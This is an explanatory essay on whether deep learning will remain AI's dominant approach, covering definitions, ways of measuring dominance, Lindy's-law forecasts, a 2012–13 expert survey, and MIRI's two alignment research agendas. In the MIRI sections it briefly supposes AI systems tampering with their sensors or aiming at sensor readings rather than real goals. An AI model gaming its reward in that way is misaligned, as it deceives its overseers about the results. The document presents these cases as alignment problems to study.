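# Will deep learning remain the dominant approach to AI for another decade, and what that means for AI risk research

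## What counts as deep learning, and what it would mean for it to last

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers repeatedly make small changes to the numbers in a large neural network until its outputs are close to what they want. Since about 2012, most advances in AI have come from deep learning, including image and speech recognition, machine translation, programs that beat the world's best Go players, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Other methods led the field in earlier decades, and another could replace deep learning. Whether it stays dominant for ten more years matters especially to people who work on the safety of advanced AI, because much of their research assumes that dangerous systems, if they ever come, will be neural networks.

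People who disagree about the answer often turn out to mean different things by "deep learning", or by "last".

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its own numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding, and then applies a small distortion, such as turning every negative result into zero. Without the distortion, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first.

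Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. A large language model (LLM) is a network that learns to predict text, so its right answers come from the text itself. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

François Chollet and Matthew Watson, in the third edition (2025) of their textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, work through the case of a single weight. At a value of 0.3 the loss is 0.5. Raise the weight to 0.35 and the loss goes up to 0.6; lower it to 0.25 and the loss drops to 0.4. The loss therefore climbs by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, which is a slope of 2. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope:

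new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.025, the new weight is 0.3 − 0.025 × 2 = 0.25, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The gradient is the list of such slopes, one for every weight in the network. Training repeats this correction over many batches of examples.

Testing each weight separately, as in this example, would take two runs of the network per weight, which is impractical with billions of weights. Backpropagation instead computes all the slopes together, using calculus to work backwards from the loss through the layers. This is possible because every operation in the network is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight makes a small, predictable change in the loss. The slopes are accurate only close to the current weights, so each training step has to be small. The weights come from these steps, and nobody decides what any particular weight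 should be.

### A strict definition and a loose one

Under a strict definition, deep learning uses an artificial neural network with many layers, whose computations are differentiable. Training runs end to end, which means it adjusts all the layers together to reduce a single loss.

Chollet and Watson's *Deep Learning with Python* defines deep learning more loosely, as "a multistage way to learn data representations". A representation is a re-description of the input that makes the task easier. A photograph, for example, might be described as a set of edges and then as a set of shapes. The book presents neural networks and backpropagation as the means of learning representations, but the definition would still apply if other methods replaced them.

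Both definitions include ChatGPT, but some more unusual systems meet only one of them. In *Deep Forest*, Zhou and Feng (2017) asked whether deep learning could work without differentiable parts, and built a layered system out of decision trees, which sort a case by a series of simple tests. In their basic illustration, each level has four "forests" of 500 trees each. Every forest estimates how likely each possible answer is, so with three possible answers a level produces 12 numbers, which the next level receives alongside the original input. The procedure adds levels until accuracy stops improving. The system uses no gradients and no neural network, but Zhou and Feng call it deep learning because it processes the data in stages and creates new features as it goes.

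Evolution strategies are harder to classify, because they keep the neural network but drop the gradient. The program makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, scores all the copies, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model from scratch this way. The model computes only in whole numbers, which makes it poorly suited to backpropagation. With 1,048,576 noisy copies, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a transformer (the 2017 network design behind most LLMs) trained by backpropagation. Both losses are far worse than those of full-sized language models, so the experiment shows little more than that the method can work. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025)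 applied evolution strategies to models with billions of weights, but only for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a trained model to particular tasks.

A third definition comes from *For the Record* (2023), a pseudonymous forum post predicting that deep learning will not produce superintelligence. By its rule of thumb, a deep learning system has millions of randomly initialised parameters, arranged in largely uniform layers and updated by a simple algorithm "like backpropagation".

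| System | Strict definition | Chollet and Watson's core definition | Forum rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer LLM, trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM fine-tuned by evolution strategies (Qiu and colleagues) | Yes, except for the last stage | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-number language model (Sarkar and colleagues) | No | Yes | Probably, if large enough |
| Layered decision trees (Zhou and Feng) | No | Yes, if the model need not be a neural network | No |

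The strict definition is better for a forecast, mostly because the loose one is so hard to prove wrong. Chollet and Watson write that deep learning is "here to stay", but allow that many decades from now people may have replaced neural networks with something that inherits from them. Almost any future method could count as inheriting from them. One commenter under *For the Record* went further and claimed that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, which would make deep learning's survival true by definition.

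Under the strict definition, deep learning would end if every laboratory swapped backpropagation for evolution strategies and changed nothing else, though hardly anyone would describe the event that way. The two methods can also compute nearly the same update. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the evolutionary update converges to the gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks faster than one over the square root of that number. A forecast should therefore use the strict definition but report a switch of this kind separately, as a border case.

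A paradigm is the family of methods that most leading systems and most researchers in a field use at a given time. Persistence means the paradigm stays dominant for a stated further period, usually ten years. A successor is a method from outside deep learning that replaces it as the basis of the leading systems.

### Transformers, deep learning, machine learning, AI

Many disputes about the future of deep learning are actually about a broader or narrower category. AI is the broadest and covers any effort to automate intellectual work. It includes symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program finds its own rules from examples, and it includes ordinary decision trees. Deep learning is a part of machine learning that includes transformer LLMs, image recognisers, image generators and game-playing networks.

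"LLMs are a dead end" and "deep learning will last" can therefore both be correct. If a different neural network, trained by gradient descent on video, replaced LLMs in 2030, the industry would change greatly but the paradigm would still be deep learning. Replacing the transformer wouldn't end deep learning either, since the transformer is only one design for a neural network. RWKV7, which Sarkar and colleagues used in some of their experiments, is an LLM but not a transformer. It is a recurrent model, which reads text in sequence while carrying forward a memory of fixed size. Most rival designs of recent years are similarly hard to classify.

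Hybrid systems do not fit neatly into the nesting. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional tree search (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020, *A narrowing of AI research?*). A reasonable rule is to classify a hybrid by the part that would be hardest to replace, though people will apply that rule differently.

### Three claims that sound alike

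Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most cognitive work about as well as people. Three claims about it and deep learning tend to run together:

1. Dominance: deep learning will still be the dominant paradigm in ten years.
2. First AGI: the first AGI will be a deep learning system.
3. Scaling: present methods, given more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI.

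None of the three claims implies another. Suppose that in 2036 deep learning leads every branch of AI but making networks bigger no longer improves them, and that in 2050 a quite different method produces the first AGI. Then the dominance claim is true and the other two are false. If instead the first AGI arrives in 2031 as a neural network with a new kind of memory that scaling could not have produced, and by 2036 it has helped its builders replace neural networks altogether, only the first-AGI claim is true. Only the scaling claim is true if a large enough transformer would have reached AGI but cost more than anyone would pay, and a cheaper method other than deep learning took over the field and reached AGI first.

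The distinction changes how one reads forecasts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asked the public, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Around October 2024, the median answer among 267 forecasters was 95%. The mean was 84.8%, so some forecasters must have answered much lower. A forecaster who answered 95% could hold any view on scaling, and could expect deep learning to be obsolete soon after AGI arrives.

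The phrase "based on" is also ambiguous. *For the Record* separates a weak thesis, that deep learning will not be sufficient for superintelligence, from a strong one, that the first superintelligence will not contain any deep learning. By the post's own terms, a few neural layers for processing images would refute the strong thesis, yet such a system would hardly be "based on" deep learning in the sense most forecasters have in mind. Sceptics of deep learning mostly hold views in the wide range between "not enough by itself" and "not used at all".

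### Measuring dominance

The obvious test of dominance is which method gets the best results, and the answer depends on which tasks count. In 2017, deep learning was well ahead in vision and speech, but Zhou and Feng noted that tree-based methods were winning many of the contests on Kaggle, a site for data-analysis competitions. For questions about risk, the natural test is which method produces the most capable general systems.

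Counting papers by keyword seems more objective but can mislead, because authors stop listing a method as a keyword once everybody uses it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, which is 19% of that year's 19,800. But the largest single topic label of 2025, "large language models", covered only about 1,296 papers. The label "deep learning" must therefore have covered fewer than one paper in fifteen, even though deep learning underlay most of the field.

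Different ways of counting papers can give very different estimates of how much research concerns LLMs. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, used an LLM to classify papers. By late 2024, the share rated as related to LLMs exceeded 75% in its collection of papers from ACL, the main association for language-processing research. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the label "large language models" covers 447 of the 4,547 papers at the 2025 ACL conference, or about 10%. The collections and dates differ somewhat, but most of that sevenfold gap probably comes from the counting method. A claim that a method "now has 10% of papers" therefore means very little unless we know how the papers were counted.

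Paper counts also give poor warning of a paradigm change. Khanbayov and Kurban found that major topics can stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three. Their early-warning signs, designed on data up to 2021, identified 63% of the surges of 2023 to 2025, but only 27% of the topics they flagged went on to surge, twice the 13.5% rate for topics in general. A successor to deep learning could plausibly have only a few dozen papers a year shortly before it took over. A sharp rise in paper counts also need not mean that a successor has appeared, since the surge of LLMs was a change of topic within deep learning.

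The third measure is a method's share of computing power and money, which can differ from its share of papers because companies and universities do different work. Klinger and colleagues analysed AI preprints and found that private-sector researchers specialise in deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods. In a hypothetical case where companies write 20% of papers and pay for 90% of computing, a new method adopted by every academic but no company would account for 80% of papers and 10% of computing.

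Investment can also lag behind results. Klinger and colleagues describe how the things that complement a technology can make it more attractive than its merits alone would. For deep learning, these include graphics chips, software, datasets and trained staff. They compare this with the QWERTY keyboard and the combustion engine. With this kind of lock-in, a better method might win on some benchmarks for years while investment stayed with deep learning. When the measures disagree, the method behind the most capable systems should count as dominant, at least for anyone concerned with what those systems might do.

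### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and its methods depend partly on how those systems are made. An engineer can look up the goal in a program of handwritten rules, but any goal a neural network has is spread over billions of weights set by gradient descent. Some alignment researchers therefore work on the training signal, for example by turning human ratings of the system's answers into the loss. Others try to interpret the weights and the activity of the layers directly. Both kinds of work require something like a neural network, and the first usually requires gradients as well. Testing a finished system's behaviour requires only inputs and outputs, and mathematical work on idealised reasoners assumes even less. A move away from deep learning need not make even the research that relies on neural networks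 entirely inapplicable. For example, a network trained by evolution strategies would fall outside the strict definition of deep learning, but researchers could still examine its weights and layers.

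## Earlier approaches to AI, and what their lifetimes predict

Every approach that led AI research before deep learning eventually lost its lead. Some observers infer that deep learning must soon lose its lead too. Others use a formula based only on deep learning's age, which gives it slightly better than even odds of leading for another ten years. Both arguments depend on a history that authors divide up differently.

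### From handwritten rules to ImageNet

AI became a research field in 1956, when John McCarthy organised a summer workshop on it at Dartmouth College. For about three decades afterwards the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote rules by hand. It suited chess and logic puzzles, where the rules are few and exact, but did badly at recognising faces or translating sentences, because nobody could state the rules people follow when they do these things.

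Neural networks are almost as old. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to sort simple patterns by adjusting one layer of weights, and work on such networks flourished in the 1960s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that a single-layer network cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers removes this limit, but researchers had no good way to train the extra layers until backpropagation. After backpropagation became widely known in 1986, neural networks had a short revival, then nearly died out again.

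Symbolic AI was most popular in the 1980s, when it was used to build expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Some ambitious projects tried to do the same for common sense. The journalist Karen Hao, in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), argues that these systems declined because they needed too many rules before they could do anything useful, and writing the rules raised costs and slowed the work. No single experiment ended the use of expert systems. Machine learning needed no handwritten rules, and by the early 2000s the field had largely switched to it.

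For the next decade or so, no kind of machine learning was clearly ahead. Bayesian networks, popular in the 1990s, record which facts make others more likely and use this to calculate probabilities. Support vector machines, popular in the 2000s, find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories of examples. With most of these methods, people still had to decide which features of the raw data to measure, which was slow and difficult for photographs.

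A 2012 result in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising what photographs show, ended this period. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, which learned its own features from the images. They won by more than ten percentage points, an unprecedented margin for the contest. Computer vision researchers took up deep learning first, and other parts of AI followed.

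### The study of 16,625 papers

In her article, Hao tried to see what would come after deep learning. Her team at *MIT Technology Review* downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers, up to 18 November 2018, and tracked how often particular words appeared from year to year.

Three changes stood out. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" gave way to "data", "network" and "performance", as machine learning replaced handwritten knowledge. From the early 2010s, neural networks grew more popular than rivals such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines. In the few years before the study, a growing share of papers mentioned reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards and penalties.

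Hao then fitted these changes into a longer pattern, with a different technique on top in each decade:

- late 1950s and 1960s: neural networks
- 1970s: symbolic approaches
- 1980s: knowledge-based systems, including expert systems
- 1990s: Bayesian networks
- 2000s: support vector machines
- 2010s: neural networks again

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. She concluded that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end". Domingos had no successor to deep learning in mind.

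The magazine seems to have softened this claim after publication. In a blog's copy of Hao's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, dated the day of publication, the summary line reads that the era "is coming to an end". In a copy saved three years later, it reads "may come to an end". The stronger version had already spread to the news site Futurism, where Robitzki's short report, *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, used it in the headline and added that enthusiasm for machine learning research seemed to be dying down. Hao's article reports no such decline.

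The word counts don't support even the weaker version. That section of arXiv goes back only to 1993, so the first three entries in the list come from general history, not the data. Hao describes "steady competition" between methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with Bayesian networks and support vector machines each dominating a decade. Deep learning is the only technique that clearly took over in the data. The growth of reinforcement learning wasn't a sign of deep learning's decline, since the best-known success of reinforcement learning at the time, AlphaGo, used deep neural networks.

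Deep learning has grown enormously since 2018, mainly through large language models. The biggest change of those years was the transformer, a new kind of neural network that had already been published when Hao's team collected the papers. In April 2026 *MIT Technology Review* listed the ten things that matter in AI. According to the trade publication TechTarget (2026), the list named "LLMs+", meaning better LLMs, as what comes after LLMs. Domingos may still be right about the 2020s, which have more than three years left. But anyone who left deep learning in 2019 because they expected it to end soon would have missed its most productive years so far.

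### A formula for how long things last

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a way of forecasting that ignores predecessors. He thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing made the date of his visit special, so it was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's lifetime and had a 50% chance of being in the middle half. If he was at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it would stand for another two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range. Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), where he estimated with 95% confidence that the human species would have a total lifetime of 0.2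 to 8 million years.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose something has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* years in total. The fraction of its life that has passed is *a/T*. If we are looking at a random moment, that fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a + t*, or in other words if the fraction *a/T* is no bigger than *a/(a + t)*. The probability that a random number between 0 and 1 is no bigger than *a/(a + t)* is just *a/(a + t)*, so:

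chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *a / (a + t)*

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that a thing will last as long again as it already has. Many people call this Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where show-business regulars supposedly judged a show's prospects by how long it had run.

If we count from the ImageNet result, *a* is 14 for deep learning, and the chance that it lasts ten more years is 14/24, or 58%. The table gives the same calculation for some other cases.

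| Approach | Counted from | Age in years | Chance of leading for ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, in 2026 | 2012 | 14 | 58% |
| Transformers, in 2026 | 2017 | 9 | 47% |
| Deep learning, in 2016 | 2012 | 4 | 29% |
| Symbolic AI, in 1985 | 1956 | 29 | 74% |

Deep learning includes transformers, so it can't stop leading before they do, and the formula gets that order right. Its two historical forecasts look worse. Deep learning kept its lead from 2016 to 2026, and symbolic AI had lost its lead well before 1995. The formula gave these outcomes chances of 29% and 26%, but events with those chances happen often, so neither outcome refutes it.

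In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used the formula to argue against people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He dates transformers to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so his median waits for an advance of the same size are nine and sixteen years. He also calculates a 25% chance of a successor to transformers within three years and a successor to deep learning within a little over five, since the chance that something of age *a* ends within *t* years is *t/(a + t)*. On his argument, someone who believes AGI needs another breakthrough as large as these should therefore still allow a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within three to five years. These estimates are for the invention of a successor. Deep learning would lose its dominance only after laboratories had adopted the new method, though he expects them to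 do so quickly.

In a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander applies Lindy's law to the whole trend of rapid AI progress, which he dates from 2019. The law gives a seven-year-old trend a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years. He writes that it is better to understand the process behind a trend, and that Lindy's law is a fallback for "conditions of true ignorance".

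Lindy's law can also be stated in terms of averages, which changes its predictions considerably. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, adapts a proof by Iddo Eliazar that if the average remaining lifetime is always proportional to age, then lifetimes follow a power law. In the natural case, where the average remaining lifetime equals the age, the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of Gott's figure. For deep learning, that is 34% instead of 58%. Under Gott's formula, the median remaining lifetime equals the age, but the average is infinite because a few things last enormously long. Alexander's post describes Lindy's law in terms of the average, but his arithmetic uses the median version. With the average version, his 22% would be 40%.

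### How far to trust it

Gott has tested the rule against real cases, and the results look excellent. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, he noted the age of all 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that 40 of them had since closed, all within his 95% limits. He did the same for the 313 national leaders then in power, and the prediction held for 295 of the 312 whose cases were settled, or 94.55%.

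However, the rule's 95% limits for remaining lifetime are very wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. In 1993 the British Conservative Party had been in government for 14 years, which is deep learning's age now. The rule predicted that it would stay in power for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. It lost power after 3.6 years, and Gott counts this as a success. The same forecast for deep learning would probably succeed too, but the range is too wide to help anyone choose a research topic. These tests also provide little evidence about the accuracy of figures in the middle of the range, such as the 58%.

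The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that Gott's reasoning is wrong. Gott knew in 1969 that the Wall was eight years old, so he could not treat his visit as a random moment in its life. Once we know something's age, we can rule out any total lifetime shorter than that, but the relative probabilities of the longer ones stay the same. Gott's formula follows only if our earlier expectations had no characteristic time scale. In that case, the yearly risk of ending falls steadily with age. Deep learning's chance of losing its lead within a year would have been 20% in 2016, when it was four years old, and would be about 7% today.

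The formula can be badly wrong where a time scale does exist. Caves imagines meeting a woman on her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and one in three of living past 150, because it takes no account of how long people live. Caves also offered Gott a bet. Six of the 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department were over ten years old, and he offered to stake $1,000 on each of the six failing to reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to dogs picked out for being old.

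If Hao's list is right, an AI paradigm has a natural lifespan of about ten years. If a leading technique runs the same risk of losing its lead every year, and the average reign is ten years, its chance of leading for ten more is 37%, whatever its age. Caves also gives a compromise formula, in which the risk falls with age but still depends on a time scale. With a ten-year scale and the halfway setting that he tries out on the journal *Nature*, the formula gives deep learning a 48% chance of leading for another ten years.

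But the ten-year lifespan depends heavily on how one divides the history. Hao counts five periods before the present one, which would be a small sample even if everyone agreed on them. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, lists three earlier paradigms: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. One could reasonably merge the first two, since most of those systems ran on handwritten rules. That would leave two paradigms before deep learning, the first lasting about thirty years and the second about twenty. If Hao's list is right, deep learning is already unusually old, and none of its predecessors reached 24 years. If there were only two earlier paradigms, deep learning is still young, and one of the two lasted more than 24 years.

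Jensen and colleagues point out that new paradigms eventually replaced every earlier one. But any list of past paradigms contains only those that ended, so it can't show how soon deep learning will be replaced. More usefully, they observe that successors are often obvious only in retrospect, so the lack of an obvious replacement for deep learning today is weak evidence that none is coming.

Moving the start of deep learning's dominance by a few years changes the estimate only modestly. Alexander's date of 2010 raises the chance of ten more years from 58% to 62%, and a start in 2015, when deep learning had spread well beyond vision, would lower it to 52%. Dating the method instead of its dominance changes the estimate much more. Alexander's list of landmarks puts the first multilayer network in 1967, which would make the age 59 and the chance 86%. That is the chance that people will still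 use neural networks in 2036, which they surely will. It doesn't measure whether neural networks will still be dominant, since they survived for decades while other methods led the field.

I find the assumption of a random moment harder to defend.

Gott says not to use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Forecasts about AI have a similar problem. People were asking about deep learning's future in 2016 because it had just had a run of successes. Such questions tend to come early in a paradigm's life, when the formula gives too low a chance that the paradigm will last. If signs of trouble prompted the question instead, it would come late, and the formula would give too high a chance. The symbolic AI row in the table has the same fault, since 1985 stands out only to someone who knows what happened next.

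Gott accepts that more specific information gives better forecasts. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the odds of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He served another 2,795 days. For deep learning, the equivalent information would be about money, computer hardware and the progress of rival methods, and it should count for more than its age.

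### Measuring age in research effort

The formula measures age in years, but the passing of years does not produce a successor to deep learning. Researchers do, and far more of them work on AI now than in 2012. It may therefore make more sense to measure deep learning's age by the total amount of research done since it took the lead. The derivation stays the same, except that the random moment is now a random point in the total effort:

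chance of lasting = effort so far / effort so far plus effort still to come in the period

Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative effort doubles every three years. It would then grow about tenfold over the ten years to 2036. The effort so far would be a tenth of the 2036 total, so the chance of deep learning lasting until then would fall from 58% to about 10%. Doubling every five years would give 25%, and every ten years 50%. Measuring age by effort gives the same result as measuring it in years only if the amount of research per year has been flat since 2012 and stays flat, which is implausible.

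With steady doubling, this version gives a paradigm of any age a 10% chance of lasting ten more years, so it no longer reflects the idea behind Lindy's law, that old things last longer. In 2016 it would have given deep learning a 10% chance of lasting another ten years, compared with 29% for the version in years, and deep learning did last. Someone who thought the two versions equally plausible in 2016 should now favour the one in years by about three to one. The combined chance of another ten years is then roughly 46%, though this puts a lot of weight on a single case.

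Alexander anticipates the objection in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He argues that later discoveries are harder to make, but that fields also gain researchers as they grow, and the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. If so, years are a reasonable measure. But a constant time between advances doesn't fit well with Lindy's law, under which the expected wait grows as a paradigm ages. It fits better with the steady yearly risk that gave 37%.

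Alexander also doesn't think the two effects cancel exactly in AI today. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to contribute to the research, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The gaps between the landmarks he lists shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and then 2 between the multilayer network of 1967 and the reasoning models of 2024. This may be only weak evidence of a shorter wait, because the later landmarks are smaller advances than the earlier ones, and recent work always looks more important than it will in fifty years.

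The effort calculation also counts all AI research as a search for deep learning's successor, but most of it is meant to improve deep learning. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialise in deep learning at the expense of other methods, which suggests that work on alternatives has grown more slowly than AI research as a whole. If work on alternatives doubled every six years instead of every three, deep learning would have a 31% chance of leading for ten more years.

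## 2012 to 2016: whether alignment research should assume deep learning

In 2012 deep learning had only just become the leading approach to AI, so no one could use its time in the lead to forecast how long it would stay there. Anyone planning alignment research had to rely on the opinions of people who studied AI, who disagreed widely.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 responded: 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 26 members of the Greek AI association and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

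Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040. They also asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it, and let people choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
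| Designs that combine many mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody has thought of yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
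| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| Nothing: no method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarms of simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five options. About four in ten counted neural networks among the main contributors, but many of them may have expected neural networks to be one part among several. Today's deep learning combines neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which are the fourth, fifth and sixth items on the list, and at most 35.5% of respondents could have ticked all three. Nearly a third expected an important contribution from something nobody had thought of yet.

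Cognitive science came first even though few respondents worked in the field. The results page of PT-AI, the philosophy conference that supplied one of the groups, lists 107 respondents from computer science and 14 from psychology or cognitive science. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), which 46% of the general intelligence group ticked and none of the most-cited authors did. The most-cited authors did not differ significantly from the other groups on neural networks, but with only 29 of them, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

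Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the options, which they called an eclectic mix. They asked the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would require before guessing a date. Some respondents also seem to have ticked options carelessly, since 17.8% chose "no method will ever contribute" but only 4.1% answered "never" when asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of such a machine. The survey is still good evidence that no approach was a clear favourite. A researcher who trusted it in 2013 would have had little reason to bet on neural networks.

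### Problems meant to arise in any kind of AI

One response to this uncertainty is to look for problems that don't depend on how an AI works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, did this in the research agenda it released in December 2014. The agenda's original title referred to aligning superintelligence. MIRI later renamed it "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda about machine learning, according to a July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

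In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out four tests for choosing a problem. It had to be one that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that would help with alignment in particular and not just make AI more capable, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein expected the results to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

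MIRI looked for such problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its main example, from 2015, is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The computer has robotic factories and almost unlimited processing power, but nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal.

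Brute force works for some other tasks. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the hypotheses that didn't match the box's behavior so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and choose the answers with the highest predicted scores. It would need only those predictions, so it would never have to analyze what went on inside a hypothesis.

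The program receives no score for how much diamond exists, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in each hypothesis and count their bonds. But a hypothesis is just code that predicts sensor readings, and no part of it need correspond neatly to "carbon". Even if the programmers found the atoms, the program's model of physics might later change to one in which atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its goal would have to still apply in the new model. The programmers could instead reward the program for what its sensors report about diamond, but then the plan with the highest score might be to tamper with the sensors.

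Soares and Fallenstein call this ontology identification, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as existing. The same difficulty arises with a neural network, whose picture of the world is spread over its weights. MIRI therefore had a good case that its problem would remain if the dominant approach to AI changed, but it is less clear that a solution would still apply. A theory of how an ideal reasoner should store its picture of the world might be useless to someone who has trained a network and has to work with whatever gradient descent produced.

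MIRI answered this worry with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea of tree search made practical chess programs possible. Soares and Fallenstein admit that practice has often come before theory. They claim only that some theory has to come first when mistakes could kill people.

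MIRI chose agent foundations because it thought AI builders would need the theory whichever kind of software succeeded. It did not predict that deep learning, or any other approach, would succeed or fail.

### MIRI's second agenda

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time on the new question of what happens if techniques similar to present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI. Its reason was that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. Slides from a MIRI workshop that August (MIRI, 2016) list the assumptions behind the work: that future AI might be substantially similar to existing machine learning systems, that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that it would be useful to study systems that carry out limited tasks instead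 of pursuing large goals of their own.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists eight problems. The first starts from an old parable about a neural network built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to detect that its examples did not show how to classify a Soviet tank under cloud, and to ask a person. A second problem is how to get a system to help people check its work. In MIRI's example, a program writes stories, and the person judging them needs to know whether a story is plagiarised but may be unable to tell from reading it. In a third example, a machine that has studied 100 burritos should make more of them without drifting towards tiny ones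 that are cheaper to produce.

These problems concern systems that learn from examples or rewards, which researchers in agent foundations did not assume. The two lines of work still overlapped somewhat. The fourth problem, how a system could aim to put a strawberry in a room rather than make its sensors register one, is the diamond problem applied to machine learning. Taylor and colleagues also set a much stricter standard of success than is usual in the field. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after some initial period, and they wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems.

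To hedge, MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on the new agenda and half on agent foundations, according to *New paper* (2016), its July post introducing the agenda. MIRI expected the new agenda to help more if advanced AI came relatively soon and descended fairly directly from current methods, while agent foundations was "more agnostic" about both. MIRI also hoped that the new topics would draw in machine learning researchers, who could more easily connect them to their own work.

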